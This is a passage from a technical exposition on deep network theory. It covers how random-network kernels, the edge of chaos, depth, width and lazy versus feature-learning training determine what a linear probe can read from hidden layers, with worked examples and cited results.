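In Poole and colleagues' simulations with tanh and 1,000 units per layer, the cosines followed the predicted map and took about 20 layers to settle. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) described this process with depth scales, which limit how far information travels through a random network. In the ordered phase, the gap falls by a factor of $e$ every $-1/\ln\chi_1$ layers, or about 9.5 layers if $\chi_1 = 0.9$. This depth scale goes to infinity at the critical line.

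For ReLU, the slope $\phi'$ is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$, and a network without biases is critical at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$. PyTorch's default of $\sigma_w^2 = 1/3$ gives $\chi_1 = 1/6$, and its default biases are random with variance $1/(3N)$. These biases are tiny, but the signal shrinks about sixfold per layer, so in a plain network with 768 units per layer the biases outweigh it after about five layers. From then on, the gap also falls about sixfold per layer. Untrained copies with the wrong initializer can therefore give a badly misleading baseline for a deep layer.

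### What a probe can read in each phase

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) calculates how each phase affects kernel regression. It concentrates on the NTK but also gives results for the conjugate kernel. The table shows the conjugate kernel results after $l$ layers, for a smooth nonlinearity, inputs of equal length and centred labels. The slope of the cosine map at $c^*$ is $\chi_{c^*} < 1$.

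| Phase | Cosine between distinct inputs | Prediction for a new input, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Approaches 1, with a gap proportional to $\chi_1^l$ | Still depends on the input at any depth |
| Critical | Approaches 1, with a gap proportional to $1/l$ | Fades as $1/l$ |
| Chaotic | Approaches $c^*$, with differences proportional to $\chi_{c^*}^l$ | Fades as $\chi_{c^*}^l$ |

The ordered phase is less harmful to an unpenalized probe than it seems, even though it makes all activations converge. Once the gaps between activations are small, each further layer multiplies them all by the same factor, so the centred kernel shrinks but keeps its shape. The probe can undo the shrinking by using larger weights.

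This has practical limits. A fixed ridge penalty soon becomes much larger than the remaining differences, so the researcher has to tune it separately for each layer. Rounding also destroys information. If $\chi_1 = 0.5$, 24 layers shrink the gap by a factor of about 17 million, which is the limit of single-precision numbers. Centring the activations before computing the Gram matrix preserves the differences through more layers, because the distance between two activation vectors shrinks only as the square root of the gap.

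In the chaotic phase, the training inputs stay well separated, so a probe can fit any labels. But a new input becomes equally similar to every training input, so the probe predicts the mean label. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained whole convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Deep in the chaotic phase, the networks reached perfect accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy, about 10%, on test images.

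They also showed that differences between image positions die out faster than differences between whole images. Without pooling, the kernel of a deep random convolutional network therefore becomes almost the same as that of a fully connected one.

### Four inputs after two and three layers

The four-input example shows these changes in a critical ReLU network. Inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. Opposite inputs are one layer behind, with cosines of 0, 0.318 and 0.494. The Gram matrix has the same eigenvectors at every depth, with these eigenvalues:

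| Function of the input | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.637 | 2.306 | 2.703 |
| Each coordinate | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.506 |
| XOR | 0.363 | 0.331 | 0.284 |
| XOR divided by coordinate | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

At a fixed penalty, both the coordinates and XOR are harder to read from deeper layers. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a probe on the first layer outputs 0.91 times the true value for a coordinate and 0.78 times for XOR. On the third layer, these factors fall to 0.84 and 0.74. The coordinates lose more, so the kernel's bias toward them over XOR weakens with depth.

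This preference eventually disappears with depth. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the gap between inputs at right angles after $l$ layers. The coordinate eigenvalue is $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ and the XOR eigenvalue is $2\varepsilon_l - \varepsilon_{l-1}$. In a deep network, successive gaps are almost equal, so the two eigenvalues are almost equal.

This does no harm here because the training set contains every possible input, but in general it ruins the probe. If all the eigenvalues except the constant function's are equal, every pair of distinct inputs is equally similar, so the training labels carry no information about a new input.

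### How slowly the cosine approaches 1

For a small gap $\varepsilon$, the ReLU formula gives

$$\varepsilon_{l+1} \approx \varepsilon_l - \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{3\pi}\,\varepsilon_l^{3/2}.$$

There is no exponential decay because $\chi_1 = 1$, and the correction shrinks faster than the gap itself. Substituting $g_l = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon_l}$ turns this into steps of nearly constant size:

$$g_{l+1} \approx g_l + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{3\pi} \approx g_l + 0.15 .$$

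After many layers $g_l \approx \sqrt{2}\,l/(3\pi)$, so the gap falls as

$$\varepsilon_l \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2\,l^2} \approx \frac{44}{l^2}.$$

Xiao and colleagues give this result, which is an approximation for very deep networks. For inputs at right angles, it gives 0.44 at 10 layers, where the exact recursion gives 0.13, and 0.0044 at 100 layers, where the recursion gives 0.0036. Without biases, the same law holds for any weight variance, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights doesn't change its cosines.

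With each added layer, the gap between two inputs (one minus their cosine) depends less on its starting size. A pair at right angles starts with a gap ten times that of a pair with a cosine of 0.9. This ratio falls to 2.9 after 10 layers and to about 1.2 after 100. A probe generalizes by treating similar inputs similarly, so it needs this contrast between near and far pairs.

With smooth nonlinearities, the critical gap falls more slowly. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the approximation $\varepsilon_l = \varepsilon_0/(1 + \kappa\varepsilon_0 l)$, where $\kappa$ measures the curvature of the nonlinearity over the range of typical pre-activations and is unrelated to the effective penalty in the learning-curve formula. Lower curvature preserves more of the input but makes the network more linear, so the network adds fewer nonlinear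 features. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes this trade-off for the NTK of critical networks. The kernel matrix is almost rank 1 when the product of curvature and depth is too small, and the kernel distinguishes only between identical and non-identical inputs when that product is too large.

### The same function space at every depth

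A theorem in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) seems to contradict all this. It applies to inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where the eigenfunctions are polynomials called spherical harmonics. For every fixed depth of at least two hidden layers, the eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel fall as $k^{-d-2}$ with the degree $k$, so all these kernels have the same function space. A single hidden layer without biases gives the same rate for even degrees but can't express odd degrees above 1.

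How fast the eigenvalues decay at high degrees depends on how the kernel behaves when two inputs almost coincide. The $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ term sets this rate and also drives the slow approach to 1. Stacking layers adds up this term's coefficients but doesn't change its exponent, so depth multiplies the high-degree eigenvalues by a factor that grows linearly with the number of layers.

Kernels with the same function space can still give very different predictions. The two results are compatible because Bietti and Bach fix the depth and let the inputs come arbitrarily close together, while Xiao and colleagues fix the inputs and let the depth grow. By the recursion for $g_l$, inputs separated by an angle well below $3\pi/l$ radians keep most of their original gap after $l$ layers, while inputs much further apart all end up with almost the same gap. This angle is about 54° for 10 layers and 5°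 for 100. A deep ReLU kernel therefore has a narrow peak around each input and is nearly flat everywhere else. The peak never disappears at a finite depth, so the function space stays the same, but learning a function with such a kernel takes training inputs close to every test input.

With many labels and few layers, depth hardly matters. Bietti and Bach ran kernel regression on 50,000 MNIST images using the conjugate kernels of networks with one to four hidden layers. Test accuracy stayed between 98.60% and 98.67% on MNIST, and between 90.75% and 90.89% on Fashion-MNIST. However, the theorem is specific to ReLU. With step activations, the kernel's eigenvalues fall more slowly in deeper networks.

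### The best depth depends on the property

Yang and Salman measured the share of a kernel's total variance that lies on polynomials of each degree, for inputs with 128 coordinates of $\pm 1$ and networks of up to 128 layers. The depth that maximized this share rose with the degree for ReLU, and it rose separately among odd and even degrees for the error function. Beyond the best depth, more layers reduced the share. They trained ReLU networks on polynomials and found the same pattern in the validation loss, and found a finite best depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10 too. The share is only a rough guide to the loss, because they found no precise relationship between the two.

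They also give an extreme case of too much depth. A 32-layer network with error-function activations, $\sigma_w^2 = 4$ and no biases is far into the chaotic phase. All the nonzero eigenvalues of its kernel were equal, so its random outputs are white noise on the odd functions.

The parity of three signs, the product of three coordinates of $\pm 1$, shows how a property can become easier to read with depth. On the eight possible inputs, the parity eigenvalue of a random ReLU network without biases is exactly 0 after one layer, 0.072 after two, 0.097 after three, 0.104 after four and 0.103 after five. A researcher who probed this network without an untrained baseline would see parity appear in the second layer and grow stronger until the fourth, and might well conclude that the network had learned to compute it step by step.

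### Scaling depth with the number of examples

If a deep kernel has narrow peaks, more training examples should help because some will fall closer to each test input. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi develop this idea in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. They prove that the normalized NTK between distinct inputs approaches 1/4 at a rate of $1/L$, where $L$ is the depth, so predictions away from the training inputs lose their dependence on the input. To counter this, they recommend choosing the depth and stopping time to suit the dataset. The depth should be at most of order $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between two close training inputs after one layer, and training should stop well before $1/\lambda_{\min}$, the inverse of the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

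The depth limit also makes sense for a probe. The original gap sets the starting value of $g_l$, and it matters until the steps of 0.15 add up to more than that value. A ridge penalty acts like early stopping, since both limit how strongly the fit relies on eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues.

The guarantee is limited, though, because one pair of nearly identical training inputs is enough to allow a large depth, even if most test inputs have no close neighbour. In high dimensions, additional random data also hardly brings the inputs closer together. In St-Arnaud and colleagues' example of about a billion random points in 128 dimensions, $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is at most about 1.4 with high probability. More labels can therefore make up for a random layer's depth only if the inputs cluster or vary in few directions.

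### Residual connections and normalization

A residual connection mixes the old cosine with the new one. If a block adds a random ReLU branch with $\alpha$ times the variance of its input, a cosine $c$ becomes

$$\frac{c + \alpha f(c)}{1 + \alpha},$$

where $f$ is the cosine map of a plain ReLU layer. With $\alpha = 1$, inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.38 after three blocks, compared with 0.60 after three plain layers. Xiao and colleagues analysed the limit of many very small steps and found the same law of $9\pi^2/(2t^2)$, with $t$ as the sum of the steps. A residual network therefore loses information in the same way as a plain one but takes more layers to do so.

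Layer normalization alone does not slow the loss. In Xiao and colleagues' residual ReLU network, it stopped the activations from growing exponentially but left the gap unchanged. But its position matters. Many transformers normalize only each branch's input, so every branch adds about the same variance to a growing sum. If the first branch has the same variance as the input, block $l$ contributes $1/(l+1)$ of the sum's variance at that point. For 24 such ReLU blocks, these shares add up to 2.8, so the blocks change the cosines about as much as three plain layers. This estimate leaves out attention, which also mixes positions.

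Batch normalization can remove the ordered phase, according to earlier work that Xiao and colleagues cite. Subtracting the batch mean removes whatever all the inputs have in common. An untrained network subtracts the batch mean only in training mode.

A third way to slow the loss is to weaken the nonlinearity. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023), which studies how deep ReLU networks approach a random constant function, describes earlier work that replaced ReLU with a leaky version. Adjusting the leak to the network's depth kept the angle between inputs from vanishing.

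### Depth relative to width

At finite width, the distance between two inputs varies randomly from layer to layer, and these variations accumulate. Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance between two similar inputs as a random walk. In a network with $N$ units per layer, each layer adds $\ln\chi_1 + a_1/N$ to the walk's mean and $b_1/N$ to its variance. The walk's spread across untrained copies of the network therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width.

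For tanh on the critical line with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, $a_1$ is $-1.68$ and $b_1$ is about 4. After 12 layers of 768 units, the logarithm of the squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.25, so squared distances typically differ from their usual value by about 25%. With 64 units per layer, they differ by a factor of about 2.4. Roughly two fifths of the logarithm's variance is common to all pairs of inputs in a network, and a tuned penalty can compensate for it. The rest differs between pairs and distorts the kernel.

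The drift $a_1/N$ is negative, so a typical finite network shrinks distances that would be preserved at infinite width. Caesar found that squared gradients follow the same distribution as squared distances. In a network with 96 layers of 64 units on the infinite-width critical line, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its starting value. Raising the weight variance slightly, by about $8/N$ for wide networks, largely prevents this.

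The average over copies behaves differently from the typical copy. If each layer multiplies a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average distance stays constant while the distance in most copies shrinks, because a few copies with many factors of 1.1 raise the average. In the tanh networks, the average squared distance grows while the typical one shrinks. A Gram matrix averaged over deep, narrow copies can therefore look better than that of almost any single copy, which is another reason to probe the copies separately.

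St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a similar result by Hanin and Nica that the NTK's variance becomes much larger than its mean when the ratio of depth to width is large. However, *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that the infinite-width theory of the NTK holds for finite networks at any depth in the ordered phase, but only at a low ratio of depth to width in the chaotic phase. For ReLU networks, *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023) offers a correction that predicts the angle between two inputs layer by layer, with an error of order $1/N^2$ in each.

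### The layer-by-layer curve to expect without training

The researcher can predict a whole curve by computing the kernel at each layer and putting it through the learning-curve formula, with the penalty tuned for that layer. Yang and Salman's results make this possible by hand for inputs spread evenly over many dimensions. The kernel's total strength on polynomials of degree $k$ approaches the coefficient of $c^k$ in the power series for the layer's cosine as a function of the input cosine $c$.

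The following table applies this to an infinitely wide, bias-free ReLU network with 100 input dimensions and 10,000 examples. The property is the product of two coordinates, and the probe has no penalty.

| Hidden layers | Cosine between inputs at right angles | Predicted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

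The score jumps at the first layer. It then declines because deeper kernels put more of their nonconstant variance on higher-degree polynomials, which the probe must fit with the same examples. The score for a single coordinate is at least 0.99 at every depth in the table, since 10,000 examples are plenty for learning 100 linear functions. Given enough examples, the score for the parity of three signs would start to rise only at the second layer. The score predicted by the null model can therefore rise, fall or stay flat with depth, depending on the property.

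A rise in probe score with depth is therefore evidence of training only if the untrained curve does not rise as well. In Alain and Bengio's random network on MNIST, the score rose with depth before any training. The same caution applies to layer curves for language models such as BERT and Pythia. A flat curve can also be evidence of training. If a trained network of the kind in the table scored 0.9 at every layer, training would have added little at the second layer but a great deal at the tenth. A score that falls with depth does not mean that training discarded the property, because random layers lose it too.

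## When training should change what a probe can read

The kernel at initialization predicts a probe's accuracy on a network with random weights. Training can change that accuracy only if it changes the inner products between the network's activations. In lazy training, these inner products hardly change, even though the network learns the task. In feature learning, the activations change by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider. Width, learning rate and output scale all affect how much the activations change, so the amount can differ between two networks with the same architecture and task.

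### How far the activations move

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units in the NTK parameterization,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\phi(w_i^\top x),$$

with inputs of length 1 and all initial weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let $r_j = y_j - f(x_j)$ be the error on training input $x_j$. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the squared error changes the weights at the rates

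$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt N}\sum_j r_j\,\phi'(w_i^\top x_j)\,x_j, \qquad \frac{da_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j r_j\,\phi(w_i^\top x_j).$$

Every factor except $1/\sqrt N$ is of order 1, so each unit's activation moves by order $1/\sqrt N$ if the length of training does not grow with the width. The activation vector has $N$ entries, so it moves a distance of order $\sqrt{N \times 1/N} = 1$, while its own length is of order $\sqrt N$.

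Write $\Delta$ for a change during training. An entry of the Gram matrix, divided by the width, changes by

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \big[\Delta h_i(x)\,h_i(x') + h_i(x)\,\Delta h_i(x') + \Delta h_i(x)\,\Delta h_i(x')\big].$$

The products of two changes are of size $1/N$, and so is their average. The other products are of size $1/\sqrt N$. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) bounds their average by $1/\sqrt N$, which is enough to prove that the kernel stops changing in the limit.

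The actual change is smaller because most of these terms cancel. To leading order, $\Delta h_i$ is proportional to $a_i$, which is positive or negative with equal probability and independent of $w_i$. A sum of $N$ such terms grows only as $\sqrt N$, so their average is of order $1/N$. Some corrections, such as the effect of changes in $a_i$ during training, do not cancel, but they are also of order $1/N$.

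The output changes by much more. Its change contains the sum $N^{-1/2}\sum_i a_i\,\Delta h_i$. Since $\Delta h_i$ is proportional to $a_i$, each term contains $a_i^2$, which is never negative. The random signs of the $a_i$ therefore no longer make the terms cancel, and the sum is of order 1.

The table gives orders of magnitude. The true values also depend on the task, the nonlinearity and the length of training.

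| Quantity | Order | 1,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in one unit's activation | $1/\sqrt N$ | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Length of the activation vector | $\sqrt N$ | 32 | 316 |
| Distance the vector moves | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Change in a Gram matrix entry | $1/N$ | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Difference in that entry between untrained copies | $1/\sqrt N$ | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Change in the output | $1$ | 1 | 1 |

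If the number of probe examples and the positive penalty stay fixed as the width $N$ grows, training changes a ridge probe's predictions by order $1/N$, so the probe scores before and after training converge.

At 1,000 units, drawing new random weights changes the Gram matrix about 30 times as much as lazy training does. To detect the change from training, a researcher has to compare the trained network with the same network at initialization, because the variation between random initializations would hide it.

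### An exactly solvable example

A linear network shows the same scaling without approximations. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,(u_i x_1 + v_i x_2),$$

where $s$ sets the output scale. Suppose that the vectors $a$, $u$ and $v$ start out orthogonal to one another with length $\sqrt N$, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. The output is then zero at first. Gradient descent trains the network to output 1 for the input $(1,0)$ and 0 for the input $(0,1)$.

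The output for the second input is already correct and stays correct, so $v$ never moves. The other two vectors mix:

$$u = u_0\cosh\tau + a_0\sinh\tau, \qquad a = a_0\cosh\tau + u_0\sinh\tau,$$

where $\tau$ grows during training. The output for the first input is $s\sinh 2\tau$, and the squared length of $u$ divided by $N$ is $\cosh 2\tau$. Training ends when $\sinh 2\tau = 1/s$, so the Gram matrix changes from the identity to

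$$\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{1+1/s^2} & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The NTK parameterization corresponds to $s = \sqrt N$. The upper left entry is then about $1 + 1/(2N)$, or 1.0005 for 1,000 units and 1.000005 for 100,000. The vector $u$ moves about 0.5 at both widths. With the original readout, this movement would produce half of the learned output, and changes in the readout produce the other half.

With $s = 1$, the entry grows to 1.41 at every width. The first coordinate's share of the sum of the eigenvalues rises from 50% to 59%, so a probe needs fewer examples to read it, relative to the other coordinate. With $s = 0.1$, the share rises to 91%. The final output is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell how much the activations changed from the network's accuracy on its own task.

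### Why the output learns but the probe sees no change

In the lazy case, the output learns the task while the accuracy of a probe on the layer just below it does not change. The output is a linear function of that layer, and projecting the activation vector onto the direction of the readout weights $a$ gives approximately $f(x)$. The learned answer is therefore present in the activations, but only as one component of order 1 in a vector of length $\sqrt N$. It contributes about $f(x)f(x')/N$ to the Gram matrix, in agreement with the derivation above.

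The network can use this component because its readout already points in the right direction and has a large norm. For activations divided by $\sqrt N$, the readout's weight vector has length $\sqrt N$, which is 32 for 1,000 units and 316 for 100,000. A ridge probe with a fixed number of examples and an ordinary penalty has a weight vector whose length stays of order 1 as $N$ grows. To use the learned component at full strength, the probe would need a weight vector about as long as the readout's, and the ridge penalty on it would grow in proportion to $N$. The probe must also infer the readout's direction from its labelled examples alone.

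Other probes could detect the change:

- **A probe with little or no penalty and many more examples than units.** It can find the readout's direction. For the property that the network was trained to output, its squared error on new inputs should then be close to the network's own or lower. In a layer of 100,000 units, this would take far more labels than most probing datasets contain.
- **A probe on the difference between final and initial activations.** Subtracting the initial activations for the same input removes the large random part, and what remains has a length of order 1 at any width. These differences are also nonlinear functions of the input, so a high score may not reflect the task. A suitable control is a network with the same initial weights and shuffled training labels.
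- **A probe that starts from the network's readout.** If the penalty applies to the distance from the readout weights and not to the distance from zero, the probe can use the learned direction without paying for its large norm.

An ordinary regularized probe with a few hundred or a few thousand examples does none of this. When such a probe shows no change in a very wide lazy network, the result is correct for that kind of probe, even though the hidden layer contributed to what the network learned.

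### Do lazy networks learn features?

Yang and Hu conclude that networks in the NTK limit do not learn features. They analyse fully connected networks of any depth with tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU, and consider rules for how the initial weights and learning rate depend on the width. The activations and outputs must stay bounded as the network gets wider, and training must change the output. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, training under any such rule either changes the last hidden layer's Gram matrix for some training data or is equivalent to kernel gradient descent, but not both.

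Their definition of feature learning requires only that the activations move by a non-vanishing amount. Training could rotate the activations without changing any inner product, which would not improve a probe's accuracy. The theorem shows that this does not happen in general, because every rule that lets the activations move also lets the Gram matrix of inner products change.

They apply the result to linear transfer learning, in which a researcher discards the trained readout and fits a new one on the frozen activations, as in linear probing. If pretraining leaves the kernel as it was at initialization, it cannot affect the outcome. They show that in the NTK limit, pretraining doesn't help even if the researcher then fine-tunes the whole network with a new readout.

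St-Arnaud and colleagues object to the term "lazy" because the movement of a whole layer need not vanish even if the movement of each unit does. They prove that the inner products between activations vary during training, but they do not divide these inner products by the width $N$. An inner product of order $N$ can change by order 1, as in the derivation above, while its value divided by $N$ becomes constant during training as $N$ grows. Their result is therefore compatible with Yang and Hu's, which is the relevant one for a ridge probe whose penalty is fixed for rescaled activations.

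St-Arnaud and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of text8, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured how far the last hidden layer moved:

| Measure, averaged over inputs | 10,000 units | 30,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the activation vector | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in any one unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

The distance does not vanish. Under lazy scaling, tripling the width should leave it roughly constant and reduce the largest single change by a factor of about 1.7, but both measures increased. This suggests that these networks were not following lazy scaling at these widths, though the experiment cannot show what happens in the limit.

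Another objection concerns Yang and Hu's experiment on word embeddings, which used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Each input was a one-hot vector, with a 1 for one word and 0 for all others, so the initial embeddings of different words were independent. St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that this independence explains why the NTK did so badly. With ReLU and a second hidden layer, activations for different words are correlated even at initialization.

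This correlation would not help a probe. One-hot vectors are all at right angles, so each random ReLU layer gives every pair of distinct words the same cosine. In the kernel, "king" is still no more similar to "queen" than to "carrot". The theorem also covers deep nonlinear networks, so the objection does not refute it.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a feature. Lazy networks make coordinated changes in their hidden layers, and these changes contribute to the output. But in the limit of infinite width, the changes do not make a property easier for an ordinary regularized probe to read.

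### The output and the probe follow different kernels

A lazily trained network predicts like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), apart from the contribution of its random initial output. A probe on its last hidden layer predicts like kernel regression with the conjugate kernel. The network and the probe can therefore score differently on the same property, even though training barely changes the probed layer's kernel.

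The four-input XOR example shows how large the difference can be. With one hidden ReLU layer and the scale used before, the NTK's extra term for the hidden weights adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix and nothing elsewhere, so it raises every eigenvalue by 1:

| Function of the input | Conjugate kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.637 | 2.637 |
| Each coordinate | 1.000 | 2.000 |
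| XOR | 0.363 | 1.363 |

With a penalty of 0.1, regression with the conjugate kernel outputs 0.78 times the true value of XOR, and regression with the NTK outputs 0.93 times the true value. Doubling the NTK's penalty to allow for its larger total still gives 0.87. A very wide lazy network can therefore output XOR more accurately than a probe can read it from the last hidden layer, where the probe gives the same 0.78 before and after training.

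The probe can also outperform the output, because training only the last layer works better for simple targets, as Yang and Salman found. This does not show that the network learned a feature and then failed to use it. Similarly, when a lazy network's output outperforms the probe, the difference can be explained without assuming that the network computes the property in its final step or stores it nonlinearly.

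*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) lists CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 84.2% for a linear classifier on random features and 91.0% for an ordinarily trained wide residual network. It also cites 77.4% for a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture, from Arora and colleagues' work on exact NTKs. These architectures differ, so the figures do not isolate the difference between the two kernels. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) compared kernels and trained networks more systematically. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, it found that NTK regression often did better than finite-width networks but usually worse than conventional convolutional networks.

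### Scalings that keep the activations moving

The lazy limit results from how the output scales with width. Dividing the sum over hidden units by $\sqrt N$ makes the initial output of order 1, and tiny coordinated changes in many units can then fit the labels. The mean-field parameterization divides the sum by $N$ and multiplies the learning rate by $N$. The initial output shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so the random readout no longer amplifies small changes, and each unit has to move by order 1 for the output to change by order 1. This is the case $s = 1$ in the linear example, where the Gram matrix changes by the same amount at every width.

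For deeper networks, Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parameterization, or µP. With $N$ units in every hidden layer, it changes the standard parameterization as follows:

- The output weights start with a standard deviation proportional to $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$.
- The weights between hidden layers keep their usual standard deviation, proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.
- The effective learning rate is proportional to $N$ for the input weights, constant for the weights between hidden layers, and proportional to $1/N$ for the output weights.

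Under the maximal update parameterization (µP), all weights can change as much as possible without making the activations or outputs grow with the network's width. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the mean-field parameterization.

The standard parameterization, PyTorch's default up to constants, also becomes lazy. Its learning rate must fall as $1/N$ to keep the output from growing without limit. At that learning rate, the activations move by order $1/\sqrt N$, just as in the NTK parameterization. In Yang and Hu's experiments with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as $1/N$ in the standard parameterization and stayed constant in µP.

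They also describe a family of parameterizations between these two extremes, in which each unit moves by order $N^{-r}$. µP has $r = 0$ and the NTK parameterization has $r = 1/2$. With one hidden layer, the cancellation argument implies that the Gram matrix changes by order $N^{-2r}$. For $r = 1/4$, that is about 0.03 at 1,000 units and 0.003 at 100,000. Every parameterization with $r > 0$ is lazy in the limit, but a network of realistic width can still be far from that limit.

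In a feature-learning network, the difference between trained and untrained probe scores can therefore persist at any width, but the theory does not guarantee this for a particular property. Yang and Hu acknowledge that their definition requires only that the activations move for some training data, not that the new features be useful. In the linear example, training makes the first coordinate relatively easier to read but leaves the second coordinate's eigenvalue unchanged.

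### Output scale as a control

Chizat and colleagues show that laziness does not require a wide network. Almost any model whose initial output is close to zero becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough number. For squared error, a sufficient condition is

$$\|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial output, $Df_0$ its first derivative with respect to the weights, and $D^2 f_0$ its second derivative. The first factor measures how far the output has to move. The fraction measures how quickly the derivative changes relative to how strongly the weights affect the output. If the condition holds, the network can fit the labels before its derivative, and with it the tangent kernel, has changed much.

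Multiplying the output by $s$ multiplies both derivatives by $s$, so the left-hand side falls as $1/s$ if the initial output stays near zero. In the linear example, it is exactly $1/(2s)$. Larger initial weights have a similar effect in linear or ReLU networks without biases. With one hidden layer, doubling all the weights has the same effect on this ratio as quadrupling $s$.

Chizat and colleagues first tested networks with one hidden layer on a synthetic task with 100-dimensional inputs and labels generated by a network with three hidden units. Dividing the output by the square root of the width led to lazy training and poor generalization as the networks got wider. When the researchers divided by the width instead, the test error stayed close to zero.

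They then trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with output scales from 1 to $10^7$. They subtracted the initial output so that the network's output was always zero at the start of training. Test accuracy fell substantially as the scale increased and then levelled off. To check that the network had become lazy, they measured the share of ReLU units that were active for the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% indicates that the network behaves like its linearization.

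For the final comparison, they widened VGG-11 eightfold and a residual network sevenfold:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Residual network, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Residual network, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The standard networks must have moved far from their linearizations to perform so much better. But the size of the difference overstates the tangent kernel's disadvantage, because the lazy networks did not fit the training images, although they had enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a poorly conditioned linearized model, which learns extremely slowly along some directions. Exact kernel regression would not have had this problem. These accuracies were also measured at the output, so they do not show how a probe on the hidden layers would have scored.

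In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used the same control, the output scale, to study the activations themselves. They analysed the last layer's activations for test images in VGG-11 and ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes. Their main measure, manifold capacity, is the ratio of the number of classes to the number of random dimensions that a linear classifier needs to separate them. Capacity is high if the classes remain separable after projection onto a few dimensions.

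For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose during both lazy and feature-learning training, but capacity rose more when the output scale favoured feature learning more strongly. The theory of lazy training explains this difference. Capacity, like a ridge probe, depends on the activations only through their inner products, because the random projections treat all directions alike. Those inner products barely change in a very lazy network, so capacity should stay nearly constant even while the output improves.

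Chou and colleagues relate capacity to the shape of each class's cloud of activations. If $R$ is the cloud's radius divided by the distance from its centre to the origin, and $D$ is its effective dimension, capacity is approximately $(1 + 1/R^2)/D$. Halving $R$ from 1 to 0.5 in 10 dimensions raises capacity from 0.2 to 0.5. Training can also reduce $D$ or change how the clouds line up, so two networks can reach similar capacity in different ways. A single scale from lazy to feature learning cannot capture these differences, which could matter for a probe that predicts something other than the trained classes.

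A large change in the kernel also does not guarantee better generalization. In one of Canatar and Pehlevan's 36 residual networks, training aligned the last layers almost perfectly with the training labels, but much of that change did not carry over to new images.

### Representations that improve with width

Yang and Hu's word embeddings come closest to a direct comparison of the two limits on frozen features. They trained Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their context. They tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?" The model answers by adding and subtracting word vectors and choosing the word with the largest inner product, so the task depends only on the Gram matrix. The table gives accuracy for training on text8 and on fil9, a larger Wikipedia text:

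| Hidden units | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| 256, µP | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| 1,024, µP | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Infinite, µP | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| Infinite, NTK or conjugate kernel | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the NTK limit, the model in effect picks a word at random from text8's vocabulary of about 71,000. Training creates similarity between related words, with inner products of order 1, but the random inner products between initial word vectors are of order $\sqrt N$, or about 30 times as large for $N = 1{,}000$ units. In µP, the learned inner products are of order $N$ and dominate the random ones.

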